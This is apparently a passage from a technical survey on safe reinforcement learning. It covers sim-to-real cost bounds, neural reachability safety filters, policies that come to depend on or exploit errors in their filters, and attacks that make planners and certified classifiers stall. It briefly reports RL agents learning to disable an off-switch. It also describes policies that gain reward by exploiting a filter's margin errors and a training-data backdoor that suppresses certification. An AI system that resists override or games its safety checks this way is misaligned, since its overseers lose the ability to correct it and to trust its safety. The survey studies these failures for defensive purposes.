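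*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of policies on a remote-controlled race car, with five real trials per policy, and on a four-legged robot, with ten. Policies trained with domain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both machines.

Their analysis bounds the difference. If $D(s,a)$ is the distance between the simulated and the real distributions of the next state, then

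$$\text{real cost} \le \text{average simulated cost} + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[D(s,a)]$$

where $L$ limits how quickly future cost changes with the state, and the average covers the states and actions that the policy meets in simulation. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $L = 1$, an average distance of 0.1 could add 9.9 to the cost, or 40 percent of a budget of 25. The policy influences this term, because it chooses which states to visit.

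Nobody knows $D$ in advance, so SPiDR uses the disagreement among several simulators instead. At each step, it predicts the next state with each simulator and adds a multiple of the variance of these predictions to the cost. This kept both machines within their limits. It also improved the race car's performance, because the more cautious policy drove more slowly and stopped overshooting the target.

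Disagreement between simulators is an imperfect substitute for the mismatch between simulation and reality, for the same reason as in an ensemble of cost critics. If every simulator leaves out the same effect, they agree and the penalty is small. The safety proof excludes this case by assuming that the penalty is at least as large as the mismatch. In one simulated test, As and colleagues added effects to the race car's test environment that the training simulator lacked, and SPiDR was the only one of the four methods that met the limit. The penalty evidently helped with errors that it couldn't measure directly, perhaps because slower driving is safer in most conditions.

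### A worst case computed by a neural network

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a way to compute the worst case exactly. It treats safety as a game between the controller and a disturbance. Let $c(x)$ be the current distance to the unsafe region from state $x$, negative inside it. The value $V(x)$ is the smallest distance that will ever occur if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbance as badly as possible. A program works backward from the last time step:

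$$V_k(x) = \min\Big(c(x),\; \max_u \min_w V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,w)\big)\Big)$$

where $u$ is the control, $w$ the disturbance and $f(x,u,w)$ the next state. A state is safe if $V$ is at least zero, and a safety filter overrides the policy when the policy's action would make $V$ negative.

The standard method stores $V$ on a grid. With 81 points per variable, the grid has about 530,000 points for three variables and about 280 billion for six. For larger systems, DeepReach trains a neural network to satisfy the equation approximately. The filter then treats a state as safe if the network's estimate is positive, and any overestimate near the boundary admits unsafe states.

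These overestimates have a systematic cause. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) proves that, without disturbances, a function that satisfies the equation almost everywhere is never below the true value and may be above it. The true value function has creases, for example where passing an obstacle on the left is as good as passing it on the right. A network can fit the equation on both sides of a crease but be wrong at the crease, and the resulting error is always optimistic.

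*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) penalizes errors on the unsafe side more heavily and trains the network to satisfy a stricter version of the equation, with a safety margin $\epsilon$. It tests the filters in simulated collision avoidance. In the first four rows of the table, an aircraft flees a pursuer from a starting state that a grid calculation had confirmed as safe, so an exact filter should prevent every collision within the planning horizon. The last two rows use unconfirmed starting states.

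| Collisions, percent of runs | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 3 variables, simple pursuer | 17.8 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| Aircraft, 3 variables, learned pursuer | 21.5 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Aircraft, 6 variables, simple pursuer | 14.0 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Aircraft, 6 variables, learned pursuer | 16.0 | 9.8 | 7.8 |
| Three vehicles, 9 variables | 15.5 | 12.6 | 4.2 |
| Quadcopter, 13 variables | 8.5 | 8.1 | 5.2 |

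The three-variable and six-variable versions describe the same chase in different coordinates, but the filters prevented fewer collisions in the six-variable version. In that version, DeepReach wrongly classified 1.2 percent of unsafe states as safe. Yet the learned pursuer, which chose the most dangerous manoeuvre it could compute, caused a collision in 9.8 percent of runs, almost three times as many as the simple pursuer. The misclassification rate therefore understates the risk when something in the system steers toward the misclassified states. A policy that gains reward near the boundary could have the same effect, though these experiments did not include one.

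Givens and colleagues also tested the filter outside its assumptions. They made the pursuer faster and the fleeing aircraft slower than in the filter's model, by the same percentage. With margins of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, the collision rate stayed level until the speed error reached roughly 2, 5 and 10 percent respectively, and then rose. With a margin of zero, it rose almost as early as with DeepReach. This roughly matches the theory, in which a margin of $\epsilon$ covers model errors only up to $\epsilon$.

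Even with its margin, ConDR overrode the original controller about as often as DeepReach did in most settings, although with the quadcopter it intervened on 1.4 percent of steps, compared with 0.6 percent for DeepReach. A uniform margin required more interventions. On the three-variable chase, raising the filter's threshold everywhere could bring the older methods' collision rate to zero, but those filters then intervened 60 to 80 percent more often than ConDR.

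No exact solution is available for the larger systems, so Givens and colleagues checked 200,000 random points and computed a bound on how much the network violates the equation. The bound holds with 99.9 percent confidence for 99 percent of the region they sampled. A full guarantee would require it to hold everywhere, and an optimized policy may spend much of its time in the remaining 1 percent.

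Another approximation is to compute a safe set for each obstacle separately, then accept any state that lies in all of them. In a dead end, however, a vehicle may be able to avoid the left wall by steering right, or the right wall by steering left, but be unable to avoid both walls. Jang and Xiao found that this approach accepted unsafe states in every layout with several obstacles, even with exact values for each obstacle.

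Their network errs on the side of caution and trains on the configurations where it violates the equation most. In nine layouts with a simulated car, it accepted 97 to nearly 100 percent of the truly safe states and had no collisions. The six other methods had collision rates of 0.6 to 14.6 percent in their worst layouts. The network's only failures came in three crowded layouts, where more than six obstacles were nearby and the program had to merge some of them.

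### Are optimized systems fragile in general?

In the late 1990s, Carlson and Doyle argued in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that tuning a system for expected disturbances makes it fragile to others. Their model is a forest on a 32 by 32 grid. A spark lands on one square, and the fire burns every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of squares that still have a tree afterwards. If trees grow at random, the yield falls once the forest is dense enough for most trees to connect. A designer who knows where sparks usually land can do much better by leaving gaps as firebreaks, with many small plots where sparks are common and a few large ones where they are rare. Designed forests reached yields above 0.9.

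A smaller example shows the trade. Suppose that two areas have 100 trees each, that 90 percent of fires start in area A, and that the firebreaks divide the forest into 12 equal or unequal plots. Each fire burns one plot. The best design puts 9 plots in A and 3 in B:

| Where fires start | 9 plots in A, 3 in B | 6 plots in each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% in A, as expected | 13.3 trees lost per fire | 16.7 |
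| Half in each | 22.2 | 16.7 |
| 90% in B | 31.1 | 16.7 |

The optimized design saves 3.3 trees per fire if the forecast is right and loses an extra 14.4 if the forecast is backwards. In the full model, when a forest designed for another pattern of sparks gets evenly spread ones, large fires become more common than small ones. A single tree growing in a firebreak also lets fire cross it. Neither change makes much difference in a random forest.

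Carlson and Doyle call the model a template and don't claim that it represents any real system. They support the wider argument by comparing the model to power grids, computer networks and living organisms. These comparisons are suggestive, but they don't measure how much of the fragility comes from optimization.

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, objected that the large fires follow from the choice of objective. A designer who dislikes disasters can make them rare by accepting a somewhat lower average yield. This answers the argument about large losses from expected sparks, but it addresses a wrong forecast less fully, because a risk-averse designer still needs to know where the sparks will land. Carlson and Doyle had also presented their model as an explanation of power laws, a pattern in which very large events are rare but much more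 common than a bell curve would allow. *Re-inventing Willis* argues that they had to assume other power laws to get that result. This objection doesn't affect the argument about fragility, which doesn't depend on the power law.

A more important limit is that the argument applies only when the total amount of protection is fixed. Moving firebreaks to one area leaves another with fewer, but a longer following gap protects a vehicle better against weak brakes, slow reactions and wet roads all at once. Carlson and Doyle recognize this remedy too, and describe backing off from the peak yield as a common engineering strategy. The argument therefore supports a narrower claim about learned policies, that optimization is likely to remove protection against whatever the uncertainty set leaves out if that protection reduces reward.

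### Recomputing the set while the machine runs

A single fixed set is often too large in some places and too small in others. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, compute a new one at every step, for machines that use a neural network to estimate their state from sensor readings such as camera images. They assume that noise or an attacker can change each reading by at most $\epsilon$. At each step, the filter does the following:

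1. It computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on the network's estimate, over all readings within $\epsilon$ of the one received.
2. It widens these limits by the network's maximum error on undisturbed readings. The result is a box of possible states.
3. It checks the proposed action for every state in the box and every permitted disturbance, using a reachability value computed on a grid.
4. If the action could leave the safe set from any of those states, it substitutes the action with the best worst-case result.

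In a simulation, an aircraft taxied at 5 m/s along a runway whose edges were 10 m from the centre line. An attack on the camera images steered it off the runway, but with the filter it stayed on. The calculation took about 0.03 seconds per step, fast enough for a controller that acts every 0.1 seconds. Rober and colleagues also simulated 100,000 random trajectories, and none left the runway. However, they forced each trajectory to stay inside the computed boxes, so the test supports the way the filter uses the boxes but doesn't check whether a box could miss the true state.

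The size of the box depends on how sensitive the estimate is. In another simulation, a vehicle located itself by its distance from four landmarks. Where the landmarks gave poor information in one direction, the box grew and the filter kept the vehicle further from the boundary. In a one-dimensional comparison, the sensor was highly sensitive only near one end of the track. A filter with a fixed error bound was equally cautious at both ends, while GUARDIAN was cautious only at the end where the sensor was highly sensitive.

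Its guarantee still rests on several assumptions:

- **The limit $\epsilon$ is known and has the right shape.** It is the same kind of per-pixel limit that Tramèr and colleagues criticized. It excludes glare or a sticker that changes a few pixels completely.
- **The network's ordinary error has a known bound.** Engineers measure this after training. If the true error somewhere is larger, as in the warehouse's dim corridor, the true state can lie outside the box.
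- **The model of the machine is right,** apart from disturbances within a stated limit. The value function also has to fit on a grid, which restricts the method to a few variables.
- **One direction of control is safe for every state near the boundary that the box contains.** This fails if a robot in front of a pillar should swerve left from some possible positions and right from others.
- **The box is small enough** for such a direction to exist. Engineers can't establish this in advance, so the software has to check it during operation.

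The proof also covers only machines that have a single control input or can be separated into parts that each have one. GUARDIAN reduces the problem of a margin that is too thin where the sensor is sensitive, but it doesn't detect a sensor that is consistently wrong by more than its error bound.

### How large to make the set

The obvious remedy for a set that may be too small is a larger one. A vehicle that can see 12 m ahead and must be able to stop within that distance may travel at

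$$v = \sqrt{2 \times 12 \times a}$$

The highest permitted speed is 11.0 m/s if the weakest braking in the set of assumed conditions is 5 m/s², 9.8 m/s if it is 4 m/s², and 4.9 m/s if it is 1 m/s². If the set includes complete brake failure, the only permitted speed is zero.

Jang and Xiao's quadcopter experiments include an extreme rule that accepts a state only if the drone can't reach an obstacle whatever it does. The rule never leads to a collision, but it accepted only 35 percent of the known safe states among sparse obstacles and 3 percent among dense ones. Their network accepted 99.5 and 79 percent respectively, with collisions in 0.004 and 0.16 percent of runs. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025), methods with strict safety constraints likewise kept costs low under unfamiliar dynamics but earned less reward.

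Too much caution can also be unsafe. As and colleagues compared SPiDR with an earlier robust method, RAMU, on the real four-legged robot. With its default settings, RAMU followed commands in 12 percent of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without falling. Better tuning might have helped RAMU, but a robot that must keep moving to stay upright cannot stay safe by doing nothing. If the uncertainty set is large enough, there may be no policy that satisfies the constraint, and SPiDR's guarantee assumes that at least one does. A filter that reacts strongly to uncertainty also gives an adversary a way to stop the machine.

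Information about current conditions allows a smaller set of possible conditions to be assumed without giving up safety. A vehicle that measures its grip as it drives could assume it can brake at 5 m/s² on dry concrete and 3 m/s² on the wet ramp, instead of 3 m/s² everywhere. At 10 m/s, it would then start braking 10 m before an obstacle on the concrete and 16.7 m before one on the ramp. But the grip measurement becomes part of the safety check, and if it reads too high on the ramp, the policy again has a shortcut that passes the check but isn't safe.

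## Policies that come to depend on a safety filter

Engineers often leave a safety filter running during training as well as in use, so that a machine can learn by trial and error without hurting anyone. The policy's unsafe proposals then have no effect during training. When the warehouse robot measures 1.6 m to a worker, its filter lets the gap close at no more than 0.1 m/s. If the policy proposes 2 m/s, the filter substitutes 0.1 m/s, so the robot moves the same way and earns the same reward as if the policy had proposed 0.1 m/s. Training therefore doesn't favor the safe proposal, and if someone later switches the filter off, the robot may drive at the worker at 2 m/s.

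A policy *depends* on a filter if it is safe with the filter and unsafe without it. An example is a robot that heads for a worker at full speed until the filter slows it down. Engineers can detect dependence by switching the filter off in a simulator. Margin exploitation is unsafe even while the filter is running. A robot that passes 0.9 m from the worker in the dim corridor, where the filter measures 1.5 m, is exploiting an error. To detect this, engineers have to leave the filter on and measure the distance independently.

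### Different proposals, same reward

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, analyse filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Many unsafe proposals then lead to the same executed action, which they call action aliasing. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected future reward after proposing action $a$ in state $s$. If the filter replaces the unsafe proposal $a'$ with $a$, then

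$$Q(s,a') = Q(s,a)$$

Many algorithms improve a policy by moving its proposals in the direction that increases $Q$. But $Q$ is flat across proposals that the filter replaces with the same action, so these updates don't move the policy back toward the safe set. In a demonstration with a simulated quadrotor, the best action was safe, and the policy found it in 50 updates without a filter. With a filter, the proposals never reached the safe set, and even the corrected action was not the best one. In practice, a critic's estimates are imperfect and therefore not exactly flat, which can lessen the problem.

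If reward doesn't determine which of these proposals the policy makes, the choice may depend on the policy's random starting weights or on behaviour it learned in other situations. For example, a network that has learned to drive fast in empty aisles may also propose high speeds near people.

### Testing 880 policies with the filter on and off

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, measured how often dependence occurs. They trained policies in five ways:

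- without a filter
- without a filter, but with a penalty for violations
- with a filter
- with a filter and a penalty each time it intervened
- with a filter, recording the filter's action as if the policy had proposed it

The experiments used two learning algorithms and four types of filter, each either explicit or implicit and either simplex or ASIF. An *explicit* filter checks a safe set worked out in advance, while an *implicit* one simulates whether a backup controller could still keep the machine safe. A *simplex* filter hands control to the backup controller, while an *active set-invariance filter* (ASIF) makes the smallest change to the policy's action that keeps the machine safe. Training with ten random seeds for each of 88 combinations of settings produced 880 policies, and each policy then did its task 100 times.

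The tasks were to keep a pendulum upright and to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft started 100 to 150 m from its target and had to arrive within 20 m of it at less than 0.2 m/s. It also had to obey a speed limit, which was about 0.4 m/s at 100 m and fell as it came closer.

The table gives the averages for two-dimensional docking with PPO, an algorithm that learns only from the current policy's own actions.

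| Filter | Penalty for interventions | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Violations per run, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit simplex | No | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Implicit simplex | Yes | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Explicit simplex | No | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Explicit simplex | Yes | 88% | 89% | 1 |
| Implicit ASIF | No | 96% | 19% | 115 |
| Implicit ASIF | Yes | 95% | 77% | 156 |
| Explicit ASIF | No | 96% | 23% | 127 |
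| Explicit ASIF | Yes | 93% | 80% | 153 |

A policy's dependence on its filter may not show up in docking rates alone. Without a penalty, policies trained with the explicit simplex filter docked almost as often after it was removed, but they broke the limits 155 times per run. The penalty eliminated this dependence for one of the four filters. At 0.001 per intervention, it may have been too small for the others. Penalized policies using the implicit simplex filter triggered 108 interventions per run, which reduced their reward by about 0.11, while docking earned 1. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

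Other tasks gave different results. In three-dimensional docking, penalized policies trained with the implicit simplex filter docked in 89 percent of runs with it and 92 percent without it. On the pendulum, PPO policies kept a perfect record without the filter, whether or not they had been penalized for interventions, except for the group trained on the filter's recorded actions. Without the filter, that group's average return fell from 851 to 307, and its runs ended after about 65 of 200 steps.

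Hamilton and colleagues found that policies sometimes become dependent on the filter. Even with the same task, filter and algorithm, some seeds led to dependent policies and others did not. This is what one would expect if the reward favors neither safe nor unsafe proposals. They found dependence less often with the second algorithm, SAC, but SAC policies seldom docked even with a filter, so this is weak evidence that SAC avoids the problem.

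A drop in performance without the filter also doesn't prove that training behind the filter caused the dependence. In the experiments with the implicit simplex filter, policies trained with neither a filter nor a penalty docked in 73 percent of test runs with the filter and 27 percent without it. They committed 144 violations per unfiltered run, about as many as the policies trained behind the filter. Policies trained without a filter but penalized for violations committed about one, and docked in 93 percent of runs. So the filter prevented violations without teaching the policies to avoid them, but it didn't make them more prone to violations than training with neither a filter nor a penalty did.

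### Which action to record

Among Hamilton and colleagues' PPO policies, those trained on the filter's actions docked in at most 3 percent of runs, even though recording those actions seems like a natural way to teach a policy what it should have proposed. Hamilton's group says constant interventions near the limits kept the policies from exploring. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, does advise training the critic on the executed action, because otherwise the critic credits outcomes to actions that never happened.

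Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) give a more basic reason in *Safety Filtering While Training*. An algorithm such as PPO has to learn from actions the policy itself proposed, and the filter's action isn't one of them. Algorithms that can learn from another controller's data can use either the proposed action or the filter's.

The choice can also affect whether a policy learns to resist being overridden. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) extends the usual decision problem with a rule that can change the action a policy selects. As the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) summarizes the results, the standard algorithm Q-learning ignores such changes. A version of the algorithm SARSA that learns from the modified actions accounts for later interventions and tends to learn to disable an off-switch. A warehouse robot usually cannot disable its filter,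 but an engineer who gives a policy more control over its own software should check whether it learns to do so.

### Charging for interventions

Many training methods subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

$$r' = r - \alpha\,\lVert a_{\text{proposed}} - a_{\text{executed}} \rVert^2$$

Here $r$ is the task reward and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. At a measured distance of 1.6 m, the penalty is now $3.61\alpha$ for a proposal of 2 m/s, $0.16\alpha$ for 0.5 m/s and zero for 0.1 m/s, so the reward again increases as proposals approach the safe set.

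Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested this penalty together with two other changes to training. They passed all training actions through the filter and began each run from a state where the filter could find a safe plan. A simulated drone had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds inside a permitted region 5 percent smaller than the figure, so it had to cut the path short to stay safe. The highest possible return was 250.

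| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210 | 222 |
| All three changes, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 213 | 11 |
| All three changes, $\alpha = 1$ | 214 | 31 |
| All three changes, $\alpha = 10$ | 211 | 211 |
| All three changes, $\alpha = 100$ | 202 | 202 |

The two settings with the highest filtered returns also led to the greatest dependence on the filter. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 10 lowered the filtered return by less than 2 percent and restored the average unfiltered return, although the unfiltered return varied much more than the filtered one. Every group still broke constraints without the filter, though less often at higher $\alpha$.

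Together, the three changes also cut the drone's constraint violations from 83 percent of training steps in plain training to about 0.2 percent. The remaining violations occurred because the researchers had softened the limits so that the filter could always find a solution. Policies trained with filtered actions and safe starting states reached 80 percent of their final return ten times faster than policies from plain training did.

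The changes also reduced *chattering*, in which a policy repeatedly attempts a violation and the filter repeatedly stops it, making the machine jerk back and forth. Policies trained without the filter are prone to this. In filtered flights on a real drone, the best policy trained with the filter scored 316 out of 375, compared with 264 for a policy trained without safety measures and 312 for one trained with a penalty for violations. A simple penalty therefore achieved most of the gain without a filter in training.

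Penalties also change what the policy optimizes. Markgraf and colleagues tested them on four tasks with A2C, an algorithm that chooses actions partly at random. They greatly improved performance on two balancing tasks and slightly improved it on an energy task, but slightly reduced it on a navigation task whose shortest path passes close to obstacles. A likely reason is that random variation in the policy's actions near a limit triggers interventions, so a penalized policy keeps further away than safety requires. The same loss is likely wherever the best policy operates at a constraint's limit.

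An intervention penalty doesn't discourage margin exploitation, because it applies only when the filter intervenes. The filter lets the robot pass through the dim corridor, so the policy incurs no penalty there. The penalty may even make the policy more likely to choose the corridor over a safe route where the filter sometimes intervenes.

Some policies do learn enough to work without the filter. *CBF-RL* (2025) filters actions during training and adds a reward term that favours safer behaviour. A humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed real stairs with no filter running. This shows that dependence is avoidable, but it doesn't guarantee safety in every state. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) does provide a guarantee, by alternating updates that improve performance with updates that move the policy's outputs toward the safe set.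 That guarantee covers only the states in the training data, and it holds only in the limit of long training.

### The best safe policy behind a perfect filter

Dependence might still be worth avoiding if filters limited how well a policy could perform. In October 2025, Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter doesn't. Their problem forbids failure entirely, so a policy must avoid it with probability 1. An action counts as safe if it is certain to keep the machine in the largest possible safe set. A perfect filter $\phi$ has two properties in every state of that set:

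1. Whatever action the policy proposes, the executed action $\phi(s,a)$ is safe.
2. If the proposed action is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

The theorem has three parts. The machine stays safe throughout training, whichever algorithm trains the policy. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter in place. The best policy for the filtered problem, run with the same filter, achieves the same return as the best policy that is safe without the filter, so a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best filtered return is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe return.

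The proof of the last part compares the available choices. By the first property, every executed action is safe. By the second, every safe action is available, since the policy only has to propose it. Therefore

$$\max_{a}\, Q\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big) = \max_{a\ \text{safe}}\, Q(s,a)$$

where $Q$ here gives the expected future reward of an executed action. The equality holds in every state, so the two problems have the same best return. The policy may propose unsafe actions all the time without affecting the result, which means that the theorem permits complete dependence.

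The theorem also requires every run to start in the safe set, rewards to be bounded, and both the machine and the filter to stay the same over time. The same filter must run in training and in use. The algorithm must explore enough to converge, and the theorem doesn't cover how long convergence takes.

The two properties required of the filter are the hardest conditions to meet. If the filter blocks some safe actions, the machine can remain safe, but the maximum is taken over fewer actions and the best return may fall. Any safety margin blocks some safe actions by design. Even with exact sensors, the warehouse filter would forbid distances between 1.0 and 1.5 m, so the theorem guarantees only the best policy that stays at least 1.5 m away. Keeping the extra 0.5 m may still lower the return.

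If the filter instead passes every safe action and a few unsafe ones, the maximum is taken over both, so the best return behind the filter can exceed the best safe return. Any excess comes entirely from the unsafe actions, and an optimizer that converges, as the theorem requires, will find them. We should therefore expect margin exploitation when the filter is imperfect, by the same argument that shows a perfect filter is harmless.

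Oh and colleagues tested two learned approximations of a perfect filter on a simulated car. The first filter used a network's estimate of whether the situation was safe and allowed some violations, though fewer than either of two unfiltered methods. The second filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and accepted the action if the car could come to a stop. It had no violations on either of two tasks with five random seeds, and its policies earned at least as much reward as the others. This supports the theorem well, but the car was simulated, so the test doesn't show what happens when the filter's predictions differ from reality.

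### Adding the filter only at the end

To avoid dependence on a filter, engineers could train the policy without one and add it before use. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Turning Safety into Competence* (September 2026) with simulated four-legged robots. Two robots played a game in which each tried to reach the other's line without falling, leaving the field or causing a collision. Policies trained behind a learned filter won 76.5 percent of their games and avoided violations in 90 percent.

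Adding the same filter to four policies trained without it raised their safety by up to 22 percentage points, but their win rates changed by at most 7 points and stayed well below 76.5 percent. In a second version, with one robot attacking and the other defending, adding the filter reduced one policy's win rate from 68 to 46 percent without making it safer. The policies trained without the filter kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter kept interrupting them.

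These results favour training with the filter in place. *FAITH* (October 2026) also does this and leaves safety out of the task reward. However, Wu and colleagues' robots still had a violation in one game out of ten with the filter running. Their theorem, which extends the earlier one to two players, assumes perfect filters and opponents who also act safely. Wu and colleagues leave imperfect filters as an open question, and their experiment doesn't show how many violations came from policies that had learned the filter's errors.

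### How much a second line of defence is worth

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue that dependence isn't a problem if the filter stays on when the policy is deployed. Under that condition, the argument is reasonable. People rely on a lift's brakes and don't expect the motor to be safe without them. A dependent policy with a correct filter is as safe as any other policy with that filter, and it may do its task better than a policy trained to be safe without one.

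But a lift's brakes rarely have to stop a fall, while a dependent policy can trigger its filter constantly. In two-dimensional docking, the unpenalized policies behind the implicit simplex filter triggered it on 137 of about 480 steps per run. Policies trained without a filter and penalized for violations triggered it 0.6 times per run. Suppose the filter misses one unsafe proposal in 100,000, at random. The first group would then get an unsafe action past it in about one run in 730, and the second in about one in 160,000. Optimization makes the comparison worse for the dependent policy. It can try unsafe proposals without penalty during training, which reinforces the ones that get past the filter and raise the reward, so the misses are no longer random.

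A policy that is safe by itself provides real protection if the filter crashes or an operator switches it off, but much less if the filter and the policy rely on the same wrong measurement. In the dim corridor, both would accept the route. Protecting against that error requires a different sensor, or training penalties based on independent measurements.

A wrong model is a practical concern even in careful work. For the real drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured prediction errors of up to 0.127, but because there were many outliers, they set the filter's bound at 0.052, the average error plus three standard deviations. Some errors they had already observed were therefore larger than the filter was designed to handle. A filter with a bound like this can be useful, but it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, and a policy that relies on it entirely for safety is fully exposed to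 those errors.

Dependence also matters less for machines that can stop safely. The warehouse robot can cut power to its wheels as soon as its filter stops responding, which protects people regardless of what the policy proposes. A flying drone or a two-legged robot can't do this, so engineers have more reason to accept a small loss of performance for a policy that can work without the filter. They also need to count the policy's violations when they test it without the filter, because the drone policies that kept their full return without one were still breaking their limits.

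## Whether formal margins give attackers something new

The failures described so far need no adversary, but an adversary could look for the same errors or create new ones. An attacker who wants the warehouse robot to come too close to a worker has to make it overestimate the distance by more than its 0.5 m margin. An attacker who only wants the robot to stop working can stand in its way. The margin makes the first attack harder, but it makes the second easier because the robot now keeps clear of everything within 1.5 m instead of 1.0 m, an area more than twice as large.

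We can check whether a margin has created a weakness by imagining the same system without the margin. If the attack would work equally well, the weakness is old. In some cases an old weakness has moved, and the attacker only has to target a different part of the system, such as the test data instead of the training data.

### Driving planners that give up too easily

A self-driving car's behavioural planner decides when to drive on, stop or change lanes. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched for situations in which harmless roadside objects or law-abiding road users make a planner abandon a manoeuvre it could safely complete. They tested planners from two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo (versions 3.0 and 5.0) and Autoware (one version).

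Any car should stop for a box in its lane, so the search had to distinguish excessive caution from sensible caution. Wan and colleagues wrote rules that describe when a planner has no good reason to change its decision, for example when the lane is empty and every object lies outside it. Their program varied the surroundings within these rules and recorded each case in which the planner changed its decision anyway. It gave the planners the exact position of every object, so faulty sensors could not be the cause.

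The search found nine flaws, seven in both versions of Apollo and two in Autoware. Seven of the nine could stop the car permanently. One could prevent a lane change that the route required, and one caused an emergency stop.

| Cause | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Too much clearance from stationary roadside objects | 2 |
| Too much clearance from vehicles moving in other lanes | 1 |
| Too much caution about what other road users intend to do | 5 |
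| Probable programming error | 1 |

Autoware's planner, for example, kept 1.2 m away from any stationary obstacle. A car 2.1 m wide with that much clearance on both sides needs 4.5 m of road width, but some urban lanes are only 2.7 m wide.

Wan and colleagues reproduced three of the flaws in a simulator with the complete driving software. In one run, the car was still standing on an empty road after about 30 minutes, and they confirmed from the code that it would never move. They also ran Autoware's planner on sensor data recorded from a real car in a parking lot, and it output a stop decision at every moment of the recording. Because a person was driving the car, this test shows that the flaw also occurs with real sensor data, but not what a real car would do under the planner's control.

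Eight of the nine flaws come from caution and would disappear without it, but the ninth is a programming error and would remain. A car with no clearance margin would still stop for an object in its lane, so the margin extends an existing weakness to objects that nobody would regard as obstacles. Needless stops can also happen without an attacker, though an attacker can choose the time and place. Wan and colleagues mention a Waymo car that was delayed for more than ten minutes by traffic cones, although the cones weren't blocking the road. They suspect the planner was at fault but couldn't confirm it.

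The programming error needs only a patch, but the other flaws are harder to fix. Developers may already have tuned the clearances to prevent collisions, so reducing them could make the car less safe. Wan and colleagues suggest varying the clearance with speed, since a slow car needs less room. A car that kept 0.3 m on each side at walking pace would need a gap of only 2.7 m and could creep past. The researchers leave designing such a rule to future work, because it would also have to account for the vehicle's size and the state of the road.

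Planners still have problems of this kind. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han et al., 2026) ran 20,635 simulated tests on Apollo 7.0, looking for collisions, cars that stopped moving and failed trips. It found 520 hazardous behaviours and traced them to 15 causes. These include reckless as well as timid driving, so the total can't be compared with the earlier nine. Kim and colleagues patched four of the causes, after which the problems disappeared without apparent side effects. Some planning flaws can evidently be repaired one at a time, but this doesn't show that the general conflict between safety and availability can be resolved.

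Other attacks make a car stop by deceiving its sensors. In road tests described in *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), false reflections made Autoware detect a nonexistent obstacle and stop abruptly. The paper attributes the vulnerability to the sensors rather than the planning software. This weakness is not new, because a car with no safety margin would also brake for an obstacle that appeared to be directly ahead.

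*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a less clear-cut case. As a car prepared to overtake another vehicle, its camera-based estimate of that vehicle's position was off by 0.42 m, then 0.77 m, then 1.16 m. The vehicle seemed to be drifting into the car's path, so the planner abandoned the manoeuvre. A required clearance makes this attack easier because a smaller error uses up the available room. But a planner without one would also stop the manoeuvre once the other vehicle appeared to block the way.

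### Classifiers that decline to answer

Some image classifiers come with a certifier, a program that tries to prove that no small change to the image would alter the classifier's answer. If the certifier finds a proof, the system uses the answer. Otherwise the system withholds it and turns to a fallback, such as a simpler model or a human reviewer. A self-driving car might ask its driver to take over.

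*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) showed that an attacker who interferes with training can trigger this fallback at will. The classifier behaves normally on ordinary images, but the certifier usually fails on images that carry a particular mark. On handwritten digits, the share of certified answers for marked images fell by up to 95 percentage points when the attacker controlled the training, and by up to 85 points when the attacker could only add false examples amounting to 1 percent of the training data. For traffic signs, the share fell from 83 to 41 percent in one test, even though the training method was designed to make certification easier.

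The attack never produced a false certificate, but a certificate establishes only that an answer is stable, and a stable answer can be wrong. Digit classifiers trained for certification on the corrupted data averaged 9 percent accuracy on marked images, yet 94 percent of the answers received certificates at the largest permitted change.

Much of this weakness is old, because an attacker who can corrupt training could also make an ordinary classifier give wrong answers. In most of the experiments, the mark reduced accuracy, and declining to answer was then the safer response. But in one version, the classifier still labelled 98.6 percent of marked images correctly, while the share of certified answers fell to zero at the largest permitted change. The margin creates the weakness in this case, because the system would have kept working if it had not required certified answers.

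How much damage this does depends on the fallback. Lorenz and colleagues write the average cost of a decision as

$$c_{\text{total}} = c_{\text{model}} + a\,c_{\text{fallback}}$$

where $a$ is the share of cases in which the system declines to answer. Suppose that the classifier takes 0.01 seconds and a human reviewer takes 10 seconds. If the system declines 5 percent of cases, the average is about half a second. If an attacker raises the share to 90 percent, it is 9 seconds, and a team of reviewers hired for the normal load falls behind by a factor of 18.

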